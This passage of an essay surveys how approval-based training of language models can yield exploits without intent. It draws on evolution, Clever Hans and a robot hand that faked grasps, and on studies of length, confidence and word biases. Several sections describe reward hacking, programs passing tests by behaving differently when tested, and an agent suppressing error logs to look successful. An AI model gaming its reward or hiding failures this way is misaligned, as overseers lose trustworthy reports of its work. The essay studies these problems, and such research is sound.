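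The proposed exploit in dogs is the raised inner eyebrow, which makes the eyes look larger and more childlike and resembles a sad human expression. For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019), Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. Five of the dogs had a distinct muscle for raising the inner brow. The sixth, a Siberian husky, did not, and the wolves had only a small tendon or a few fibres in its place. They also had a stranger film 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each. The median dog raised its brows ten times and the median wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. An earlier study by Waller and others found that shelter dogs that raised their brows more often were adopted sooner. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that human preferences, perhaps mostly unconscious ones, had given expressive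 dogs an advantage over some 33,000 years of domestication.

Later anatomical work undermines the claim about the muscle. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, found it in the ten coyotes they examined. De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found it in all twelve animals they dissected from four South American species, whose lineage split from that of wolves and dogs nine or ten million years ago. Most likely the common ancestor had the muscle and grey wolves lost it.

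The movement may not be a signal. In an experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, dogs raised their brows more when a machine gave them food and no human was present, and nearly always while moving their eyes. Domestication may still have changed how the muscles work. In *Evolutionary divergence of facial muscle physiology between domestic dogs and wolves*, Burrows, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that almost all the facial muscle fibres they sampled from dogs were fast-contracting, compared with less than half in wolves, but they had too few animals for a statistical test. The shelter study is still some evidence that people reward the expression, but it doesn't show that their rewards created it.

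### Evolution inside a computer

Researchers can inspect every generation of a simulation, so they don't have to reconstruct its history. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs with random changes. In engineering uses, a fitness function scores each program, and the computer makes more copies of the high scorers. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 cases that surprised the experimenters. They chose these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the cases don't show how often such surprises happen.

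Several examples come from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it. A variant's fitness is the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct answers, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks because it had no answers left to compare.

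These exploits push the score to its limit, but anyone who looks at the output will notice them. An exploit in the video game Q\*bert was harder to anticipate. An evolved player completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to advance and kept awarding points. The player scored nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000. The game's original developers did not know about the bug, although they had worked on a different version.

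In a third case, the programs behaved differently when tested. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then rose. Ofria eventually realized that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, then replicated quickly afterwards.

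Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one, so organisms could no longer use the inputs to distinguish the two. Replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during the test, and could replicate faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

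The organisms had no concept of a test, but their behaviour would look like deliberate concealment to someone who saw nothing else. It required a detectable difference between the test and normal life, and a penalty that applied only in the test. Ofria's first fix also replaced a crude evasion with one that was harder to spot.

Selection can also fit a solution very closely to its surroundings. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart, and had a perfect one after 5,000 generations. It worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of that one chip. Its performance fell when Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit. The circuit did solve the task, so it is not an exploit in the sense used here, but it shows how thoroughly an undirected search can use features that no designer would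 think of.

### How far the analogy holds for RLHF

Evolution clearly can produce deep exploits without intent. Whether RLHF can do the same depends on how similar the two searches are.

Evolution has usually had more time than training. If a dog generation lasts about three years, dogs have had some 11,000 generations with people, and the orchids have probably had far more. The long training run by Liu, Diao and colleagues lasted a little over 2,000 steps. This difference favours the critics, but by less than if a generation and a training step were equivalent. Thompson's circuit took only two or three times as many generations as that run had steps, and GenProg's programs needed just a few generations to defeat their scoring code. A training step also accomplishes more than a generation, because policy-gradient updates follow the scores while mutations are random.

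Population size gives the critics a better argument. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 answers per step, while a wild population can be many times larger. Evolution is also much better at keeping a rare success. Suppose one orchid in 10,000 has a mutation that doubles its number of surviving offspring, all of which inherit it. If the mutation isn't lost to chance early on, half the population will have it after about 13 generations. RLHF should be worse at building on one-off discoveries, since a single update barely raises the odds of making the same discovery again.

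The two processes look more alike when an exploit can develop gradually. In the 1980s, reed warblers kept 11 of 42 eggs that looked nothing like their own, so even a poor copy had about one chance in four of being accepted. Drongos were more likely to reject an egg the more its pattern differed from theirs. Every small improvement in a cuckoo's egg therefore makes it more likely to be accepted, and the cuckoo's descendants inherit the improvement. RLHF can build on partial successes in the same way, which supports the intent-free attack argument, although nature has no equivalent of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model.

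Both sides of the argument usually underrate the importance of the judge's response. Thorogood and Davies cite evidence that cuckoos lay closer copies when their hosts are stricter about odd eggs. A host that accepts any egg creates no selection for better mimicry. Similarly, if a fixed reward model scores long answers higher, training puts little pressure on the policy to find exploits subtler than length. The tricks of current chatbots may therefore be shallow as much because the judges are undemanding as because the search is weak. If developers correct for length and then for flattery, the remaining exploits will be the ones those corrections miss, as happened after Ofria's first repair. But judges can win. Ofria eventually did, drongos mostly do, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped their own attack on a reward model with two rounds of retraining.

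Human raters cannot evolve new defences in the months a training project takes. They can learn, and developers can give them better instructions or tools, but they may also relax, as the warblers did. If bad answers become rare, careful checking will seem like a waste of time, even when the few that remain are the most convincing.

Drongos also succeed in rejecting forged eggs because each female's eggs look different, so a forgery that matches one female's eggs fails in most other nests. RLHF largely loses this protection when it combines many raters' judgments in one reward model, because the same model then scores every output. The parallel is loose, since a drongo knows what her own eggs look like and a rater has no such private standard for a good answer.

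Evolution and language model training differ most in their starting points. The ancestors of a sexually deceptive orchid didn't smell like a female wasp, so selection had to build the scent, the bumps and the hinge from whatever mutations arose. A language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing, including advertisements, sermons, sales scripts and fraudulent letters, and can produce a well-timed compliment or an appeal to authority before any rater has judged it. Training then only has to make these more common, which makes up for much of evolution's advantage in time and numbers. Even a search limited to small changes from this starting point may therefore find sophisticated persuasion.

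This inheritance has limits. People have met most of these techniques before and have some defences against them, whereas a male wasp apparently has few against the right scent. Many of the techniques also began as deliberate manipulation, so if a policy picks them up through blind selection, its success would be weak evidence on whether selection can invent anything equally deep. The policy also can't learn from human writing which approach will work on its particular raters.

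## A horse and a robot hand that fooled the people rewarding them

A learner can exploit the people who reward it without learning from human writing. A horse did this in Berlin in the early 1900s, as did a simulated robot hand in 2017.

### Clever Hans

Von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans as he might have taught a child, using wooden pins and a counting frame and rewarding him with bread and carrots. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot and seemed to add fractions, read German, tell the time and pick out the note that spoiled a chord, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst recounts in *Clever Hans* (1911). Fraud seemed unlikely because von Osten never charged admission and Hans also answered strangers when his master was away.

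In September 1904, thirteen men met to find out whether anybody was signalling to the horse. They included a zoo director, a vet and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands. Paul Busch, a circus manager who knew how trainers cue animals, watched his behaviour as a whole, then observed another series of tests alone. None of them saw a signal. Their report ruled out deliberate tricks and any familiar kind of unintentional signal. Stumpf later wrote that many readers had wrongly taken this to mean that Hans could think.

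That autumn, Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer. In one test, Hans had to read a numeral on a card that nobody else could see. In another, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in his ear for him to add, so only Hans knew both. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones so that tiredness or stubbornness would hurt his results on both kinds.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
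|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed to peer round the blinders. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, which left 39 of 108 trials in doubt. Some observers mistakenly counted those doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see, which made him seem to be right about half the time without any visual help.

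The signal was a movement of the questioner's head and body. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped about 0.3 seconds later. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Hans would also start tapping, without being asked anything, when Pfungst bent down to write a note.

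Quirks in the questioner's movements made Hans look more intelligent than a plain trick would have. If the questioner moved his head slightly late, Hans tapped once too often, which looked like a miscount. Hans tapped faster when the questioner leaned further forward, as von Osten did for large numbers, and admirers thought Hans was hurrying because he knew he had a long count ahead.

### How the horse learned the signal

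Pfungst's account of the training is a reconstruction, since no scientist watched those four years, but it fits the experiments well. Von Osten would set out three pins, tell Hans to count them, and bend forward to watch. At the third tap, von Osten straightened up without realizing it. Sometimes the movement startled Hans into stopping, and he got his carrot only when that happened. The same movement came just before each reward, even as the pins, balls and words changed.

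At first the movement was probably quite large. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and moved less, so Hans had to respond to smaller and smaller signals. After the blinder tests disrupted the horse's performance, Pfungst saw von Osten's movements become coarser again for a while. Hans could hardly have learned the skill all at once, but training broke it into easy steps, much as partial rewards can help a chatbot learn a complicated trick.

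Raters could get better at giving the signal too. Hans got the number 7 right in 53% of the first half of Pfungst's own trials and 96% of the second half. Pfungst credited his own practice at concentrating on the number, because von Osten, who had years of practice, showed no such change.

A rival act allows a rough comparison with deliberate deception. A mare called Rosa was performing similar feats in a Berlin variety theatre, and her exhibitor ended each count by bending forward. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf recalls that he sat to one side and caught the movement every time, though he had missed the signal when he watched Hans. Even after Pfungst had explained that signal, visitors went back to the courtyard and reported that they could not see it. Stumpf writes that von Osten would have been "a fraud, but also a genius of first rank" if he had planned such a system.

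Hans was harder to catch than Rosa for two reasons. Rosa's exhibitor needed a movement he could make reliably, while von Osten's could shrink to the smallest movement Hans could detect. Von Osten also didn't know he was giving a cue, so he showed no signs of hiding one. The commission gave weight to his honest character and schoolroom methods, which were good evidence against a planned trick but no evidence against an accidental one. One pair of horses can't settle whether selection generally finds subtler tricks than people do.

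This exploit was deep by the measures used earlier, because it raised Hans's score from almost nothing to nearly perfect and passed inspection by experts. It was fitted to people in general more than to von Osten, since Hans responded at least some of the time to about forty questioners. Yet Hans only had to notice a movement and stop tapping, and he followed the questioner's posture even when it led him away from the number requested. A habit of watching for the signal is enough to explain, without cunning, why he strained to see the questioner when he wore blinders.

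The exploit was also limited, because Hans could give only an answer that somebody present already had in mind. He could mislead people about his abilities but not about the sums. A single trial with a questioner who didn't know the answer was therefore a better test than hours of close watching.

### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgments. People saw two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A reward model trained on these choices then scored the agent's behaviour in place of the raters, as in later chatbot training. People kept judging new clips as the agent changed, so the reward model could keep learning. With about 900 judgments, a simulated robot learned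 to do backflips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The people judging the clips saw the scene from a single angle, which gave them few clues about how far the hand and the ball were from the camera. A hand well in front of the ball could therefore look almost the same as a hand gripping it.

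The geometry probably made the false grasp easier to discover than a real one. The hand can cover the ball in the picture from anywhere along the line between the ball and the camera, but to grasp the ball it has to be at the right distance and close its fingers at the right moment. The false grasp was also easy to reach gradually, since a hand that looks nearer to the ball seems to be making progress.

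OpenAI fixed the problem simply by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Watching the original clips for longer would have helped much less, because they lacked the information people needed to judge depth. OpenAI didn't report how often the robot hand fooled people, so its effect on their judgments is harder to assess than Hans's.

New human feedback corrects some exploits, but not the robot hand's false grasp. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their feedback at the start of training, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what counts as good play, and people who saw those rallies could improve it by rating them poorly. A person who sees the false grasp from the same angle approves of it again, so new feedback would reinforce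 the mistake.

The hand's policy needed even less insight into its raters than Hans did. It began by acting at random and was trained on a number that stood for approval, so it didn't need to represent a person, a camera or a false belief. Someone deliberately faking a grasp would probably have chosen the same position, but would have had to work out what the camera could see.

### When raters see only part of what happens

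In both cases, the judges saw only part of what happened. Von Osten saw the taps but not how Hans arrived at them, and the people judging the hand saw one flat picture. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what the best possible policy looks like when judges have such a limited view.

In their model, a rater sees evidence, such as a video or a log file, and considers what might have produced it. The rater then judges the evidence by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. Let J be the true average value of a policy's behaviour, and J_obs its average value as raters judge it. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

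Raters can err in two directions. E⁺ is the average amount by which they overestimate the policy's behaviour, counting zero whenever they do not overestimate it. E⁻ is the same for underestimation. It follows that

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If no policy is both truly best and best-looking, then switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J. The left side of the equation grows, so the right side must grow too, and E⁺ rises, E⁻ falls, or both.

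In the first outcome, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the policy more, and its apparent value goes up. In the second, overjustification, the policy gives up real value to make raters underestimate it less. A post about the work, also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gives the example of a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in. The parents see more of the cleaning, but the house gets no cleaner and the child is in their way. According to the post, deception in this sense requires no wish to cause a false belief.

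In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent is supposed to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and then the rater can't tell whether the CUDA installation failed or the agent never tried it.

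Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that hiding a failure costs a further 5 points. The paper's formulas then give these values, depending on how strongly the rater suspects a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value at 20% suspicion | Apparent value at 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs both and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
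| Installs both and hides errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Installs only the drivers | 1 | −1 | −5 |

Hiding errors looks best to a trusting rater, although it is worth much less than honest logging. With these numbers, the best-looking choice switches to honest logging at 50% suspicion.

A rater's suspicion can also lead the agent to make worse choices. If CUDA installs successfully only 30% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, because trying CUDA as well lowers the expected total to 0.5. But a rater with 60% suspicion would value a log that doesn't mention CUDA at −5. The policy that looks best to this rater therefore attempts the installation and logs the result, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

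For answers that are either right or wrong, E⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Dividing E⁺ by the share of answers that are wrong gives the false positive rate. The model covers raters whose evidence would be incomplete even with unlimited time. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same framework to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did.

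Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of the rater's beliefs. In three, it found the truly best policy, but in the fourth, the policy it found still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the algorithm could not learn from the rater's choices how much each version was worth. Real developers would also have to learn what their raters believe, which is probably harder than adding white lines to a picture.

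### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the policy that looks best but does not show that training will find it. In the CUDA example, the agent has only six sensible policies, and the experiments used an algorithm that calculates the best one. The results closely matched the predicted thresholds, but the problem was too small for any policy to go undiscovered. In a language model, by contrast, training may never sample a rare trick.

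The theorem also doesn't establish how large the errors will be, or that raters will be deceived, since overjustification alone would satisfy it. It assumes that raters don't know how the policy usually behaves. If they knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, their errors would cancel out on average and J_obs would equal J. A rater who learns how often an agent hides failures can get closer to this, as von Osten might have if he had accepted Pfungst's results. He was furious with the horse when it failed the first blinder tests, but believed in its intelligence again the next day.

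The robot hand shows that what a policy learns depends on how training searches, as well as on which behavior would score highest. If a real grasp and a false one look identical, raters give them equal scores. A policy that could grasp the ball every time would then look as good as possible, and the theorem would not apply. But a clumsy policy earns more reward from the false grasp, because its real attempts sometimes visibly fail. Training probably produced the exploit because it was easier to find and carry out, even though a perfect grasp might have earned just as much approval.

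## Length, confident tone and verbal habits in approval-trained models

Like the robot hand, a chatbot can win approval easily, by writing longer answers, sounding confident or adding bullet points. The critics' best evidence is that changes like these make up so much of the effect of approval training on chatbots.

### Longer answers

Early RLHF researchers noticed that answers grew longer during training, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether length was the main thing that training changed. They trained small models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both the good and the bad answers. For the bad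 ones, it followed instructions such as to be unhelpful.

To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers scored barely higher than the untrained model's answers of similar length, and only 2% of the total gain in reward was unrelated to length. But the trained model's answers were so long that few groups contained answers from both models. With a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers shorter, 15% of the gain was unrelated to length.

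Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models imitating human annotators compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's, so a policy that had not improved would win 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after ordinary RLHF | Reward gain unrelated to length | Wins after ordinary RLHF | Wins after training on length alone |
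|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary RLHF produced. The longest of eight drafts from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty made the difference. It discourages repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful rather than an exploit.

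In the WebGPT preference data, annotators chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model had learned little from most of the comparisons, and the longer answer had usually won in the ones it learned most easily.

Better data sometimes corrected the bias toward longer answers. On Stack, the researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length.

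### Confident tone

Length is easy to see, but a confident tone can hide an answer's other faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Some crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, while others rated their overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but cautious answers contained fewer, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

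Assertiveness correlated with rated quality (0.68), though good answers may just sound more assertive. The evidence that training exploits this preference was preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a lot of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings, but the models differed in many other ways.

A confident tone makes raters worse at catching errors, even though it looks like a shallow exploit because it takes no ingenuity and isn't fitted to any particular rater. A search that finds only simple tricks can therefore still raise the false positive rate. *Style Over Substance* (2025) describes a similar weakness in evaluators, who rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

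### Formatting and public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one before they learn which models wrote them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Adjusting the results for length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) changed the ranking.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts for answer length on a benchmark with an automated judge. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other features, then uses the model to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. The adjustment raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

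*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended Chatbot Arena's adjustment to emoji and sentiment because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. None of these adjustments can cleanly separate style from substance. Arena warns that answers with a positive tone may also be better, so correcting for tone could remove some real quality from the score.

### Current preference data and reward models

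Developers have known about these biases for years, but recent measurements still find them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven widely used preference datasets. In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Markdown formatting raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points at equal length. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. Reddit users rewarded jokes and informal language, but the annotators of HH-RLHF and another dataset marked them down.

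Reward models can exaggerate human preferences or learn preferences that people don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add extra length, lists, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, one feature at a time. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

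A policy that fills its answers with jargon may therefore be exploiting only the reward model. But both reward models and people like lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from these reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

Attempts to remove a bias can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older reward model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, were more likely to score the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was long. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to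 correct answers also reduced the reward models' accuracy, by 22.6% on average.

Correcting one bias during training can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, which the penalty discourages.

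The new fault is harder to spot than the old one, as it was after Ofria's first repair, because a reader can see that an answer is too long but not that its confidence is unjustified. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the more confident answers fooled people. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a similar shift.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

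Chatbots also overuse certain words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The version that had gone through preference training and other fine-tuning used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model.

To find out whether raters like such words, Juzek and Ward generated pairs of abstracts from the same keywords. The abstracts in each pair were about equally long, but one contained many more of the words that the fine-tuned model favoured. They recruited participants from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Across 4,039 choices, participants preferred the abstract with more of these words only 52.4% of the time.

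So slight a preference can still have a large effect on a policy. Reward models usually turn preferences into rewards by a standard rule, the Bradley–Terry model. If raters choose one answer over another with probability P, the difference in reward is

r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

For P = 0.524, the difference is about 0.096. Ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured version over the other by exp(0.096/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier example of the proofs, the odds would rise by a fifth. They would be multiplied by about 11 at 0.04, which Singhal and colleagues used, and by about 120 at 0.02, which the length-penalty experiment used. A large change in a model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the exploit behind it strongly influences raters.

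"Nuanced" doesn't fit this explanation. When the wordier abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards, and their study wasn't designed to test it. Other parts of the fine-tuning may also have contributed to the word's rise. Still, the result raises the possibility that a habit can spread through training even if raters mildly dislike it.

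### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a stranger habit to a particular reward. ChatGPT users could select a playful "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained its models to write in that style. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

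The number of "goblin" mentions did not seem alarming until it rose further with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher.

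This reward applied only when the model had been told to be nerdy. Mentions still rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that instruction, probably because the same parameters produce all answers. Later fine-tuning used some of the model's outputs, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data also contained surprisingly many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

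OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they gave it an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Nobody at OpenAI intended to reward goblin metaphors, so this is a clear case of selection without intent in a widely used product. It was an exploit of a reward signal, though, and OpenAI gives no evidence that creature metaphors led human raters to overrate answers. The exploit was also shallow in the sense that any reader could see the word "goblin", although the pattern was harder to notice because a single goblin in one answer looks like a harmless joke.

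### Traits that accompany good answers

A trait can spread just by appearing in answers that people prefer for other reasons, like the favoured brand in the earlier example. In *Alignment Tampering*, researchers deliberately trained a model so that its better answers often contained the word "AI" and its worse ones usually did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, in place of human annotators.

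When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in the training data, the word tended to appear in the better answers. Only the preferred answer contained it in 41% of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance, at 36% against 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to favour the word itself, and gave the answer containing it a higher score in 77% of new pairs with similar content. The share of the policy's answers that contained "AI" rose from 19% to 100% after RLHF.

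The word also spread when the researchers selected answers with outside reward models that had no bias towards it, because the better answers these models picked happened to contain it. The growth law for strategies also implies that a habit can spread this way. Biologists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it lies close to a useful one.

With an unbiased reward model, the word "AI" should stop spreading once the policy can write equally good answers without it. With a biased reward model, it can keep spreading, because the reward model favors the word even when the answer is no better. When the researchers used a biased reward model to train a model in which the word had no link to answer quality, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21%.

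Even a weak link between trait and quality was enough for amplification. When answers with the word were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 drafts tripled the word's frequency, from 11% to 33%. Its frequency did not rise when those answers were no better. Mixing 5% biased examples into an ordinary preference dataset was also enough to produce amplification. *From Lists to Emojis* reports an even lower figure for formatting biases, under 1% of the data.

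Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features did not solve the problem. Two of them limited the word to about 60–70% of answers, but the trained policies also improved much less in quality. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons eventually slowed the word's spread, but it similarly limited the improvement in quality.

Researchers don't yet know whether such links arise without anyone training them in. They could explain the goblins if creature metaphors tended to appear in the more playful answers, and "nuanced" if it tended to appear in better abstracts, but neither study tested this.

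A hitchhiking trait is evidence against the idea that training tailors a policy to its raters, because raters needn't like the trait at all. It also means that developers can't predict a policy's habits just by asking what raters like. The trait could be as harmless as mentioning goblins or as harmful as the propaganda that the same researchers amplified.

### Whether researchers find only what they can count

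The evidence so far may favour the critics partly because shallow exploits are easy for researchers to detect. A program can count words, bullet points and emoji in a million answers. OpenAI started counting mentions of goblins because one employee happened to notice a few.

Measuring a subtler exploit also takes much more work. A doubling in length would be obvious from a few dozen answers. But suppose that training raises a rater's false positive rate from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test, researchers would need nearly 700 wrong answers from before training and as many from after it. If an expert took ten minutes to confirm that each answer was wrong, the checking would take more than 200 hours.

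One reply to this objection is that the known tricks explain most of the reward. On WebGPT, 98% of the gain was associated with length, so an undiscovered trick that works equally well in short and long answers can't have contributed much. But this calculation attributes to length everything that tends to come with longer answers, which could include plausible false claims. On Stack, more than half of the gain had other sources, and Singhal and colleagues did not separate these into real improvements and exploits.

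Movva and colleagues searched preference data without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference between two answers using a few of 32 features. A language model put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Most of the features concerned style, tone, topic or willingness to answer. In predicting which answer people preferred, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Annotators' own explanations, which the method never used, matched at least one of the features present about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from those absent.

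Simple features like these predicted raters' choices in everyday conversation better than they should have if those choices depended mainly on subtle manipulation. But the other third of the improvement remains unexplained, and an exploit that appears in only a few answers would probably not be among the 32 features. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code, because their method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is right. Their analysis would therefore have missed exploits like the false proofs in the rater's blind spot.

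## Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery depends on the reader, unlike length or emoji use, which a program can measure without knowing who will read the answer. Praise for a business plan, for example, works best on the person who wrote it. Selecting for approval favors flattery partly because people like to hear that they are right. It also favors agreement, because a rater with a false belief will think an answer that shares it is accurate. Checking more carefully would not help her much, because she would check the answer against the same belief.

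### What preference data reward

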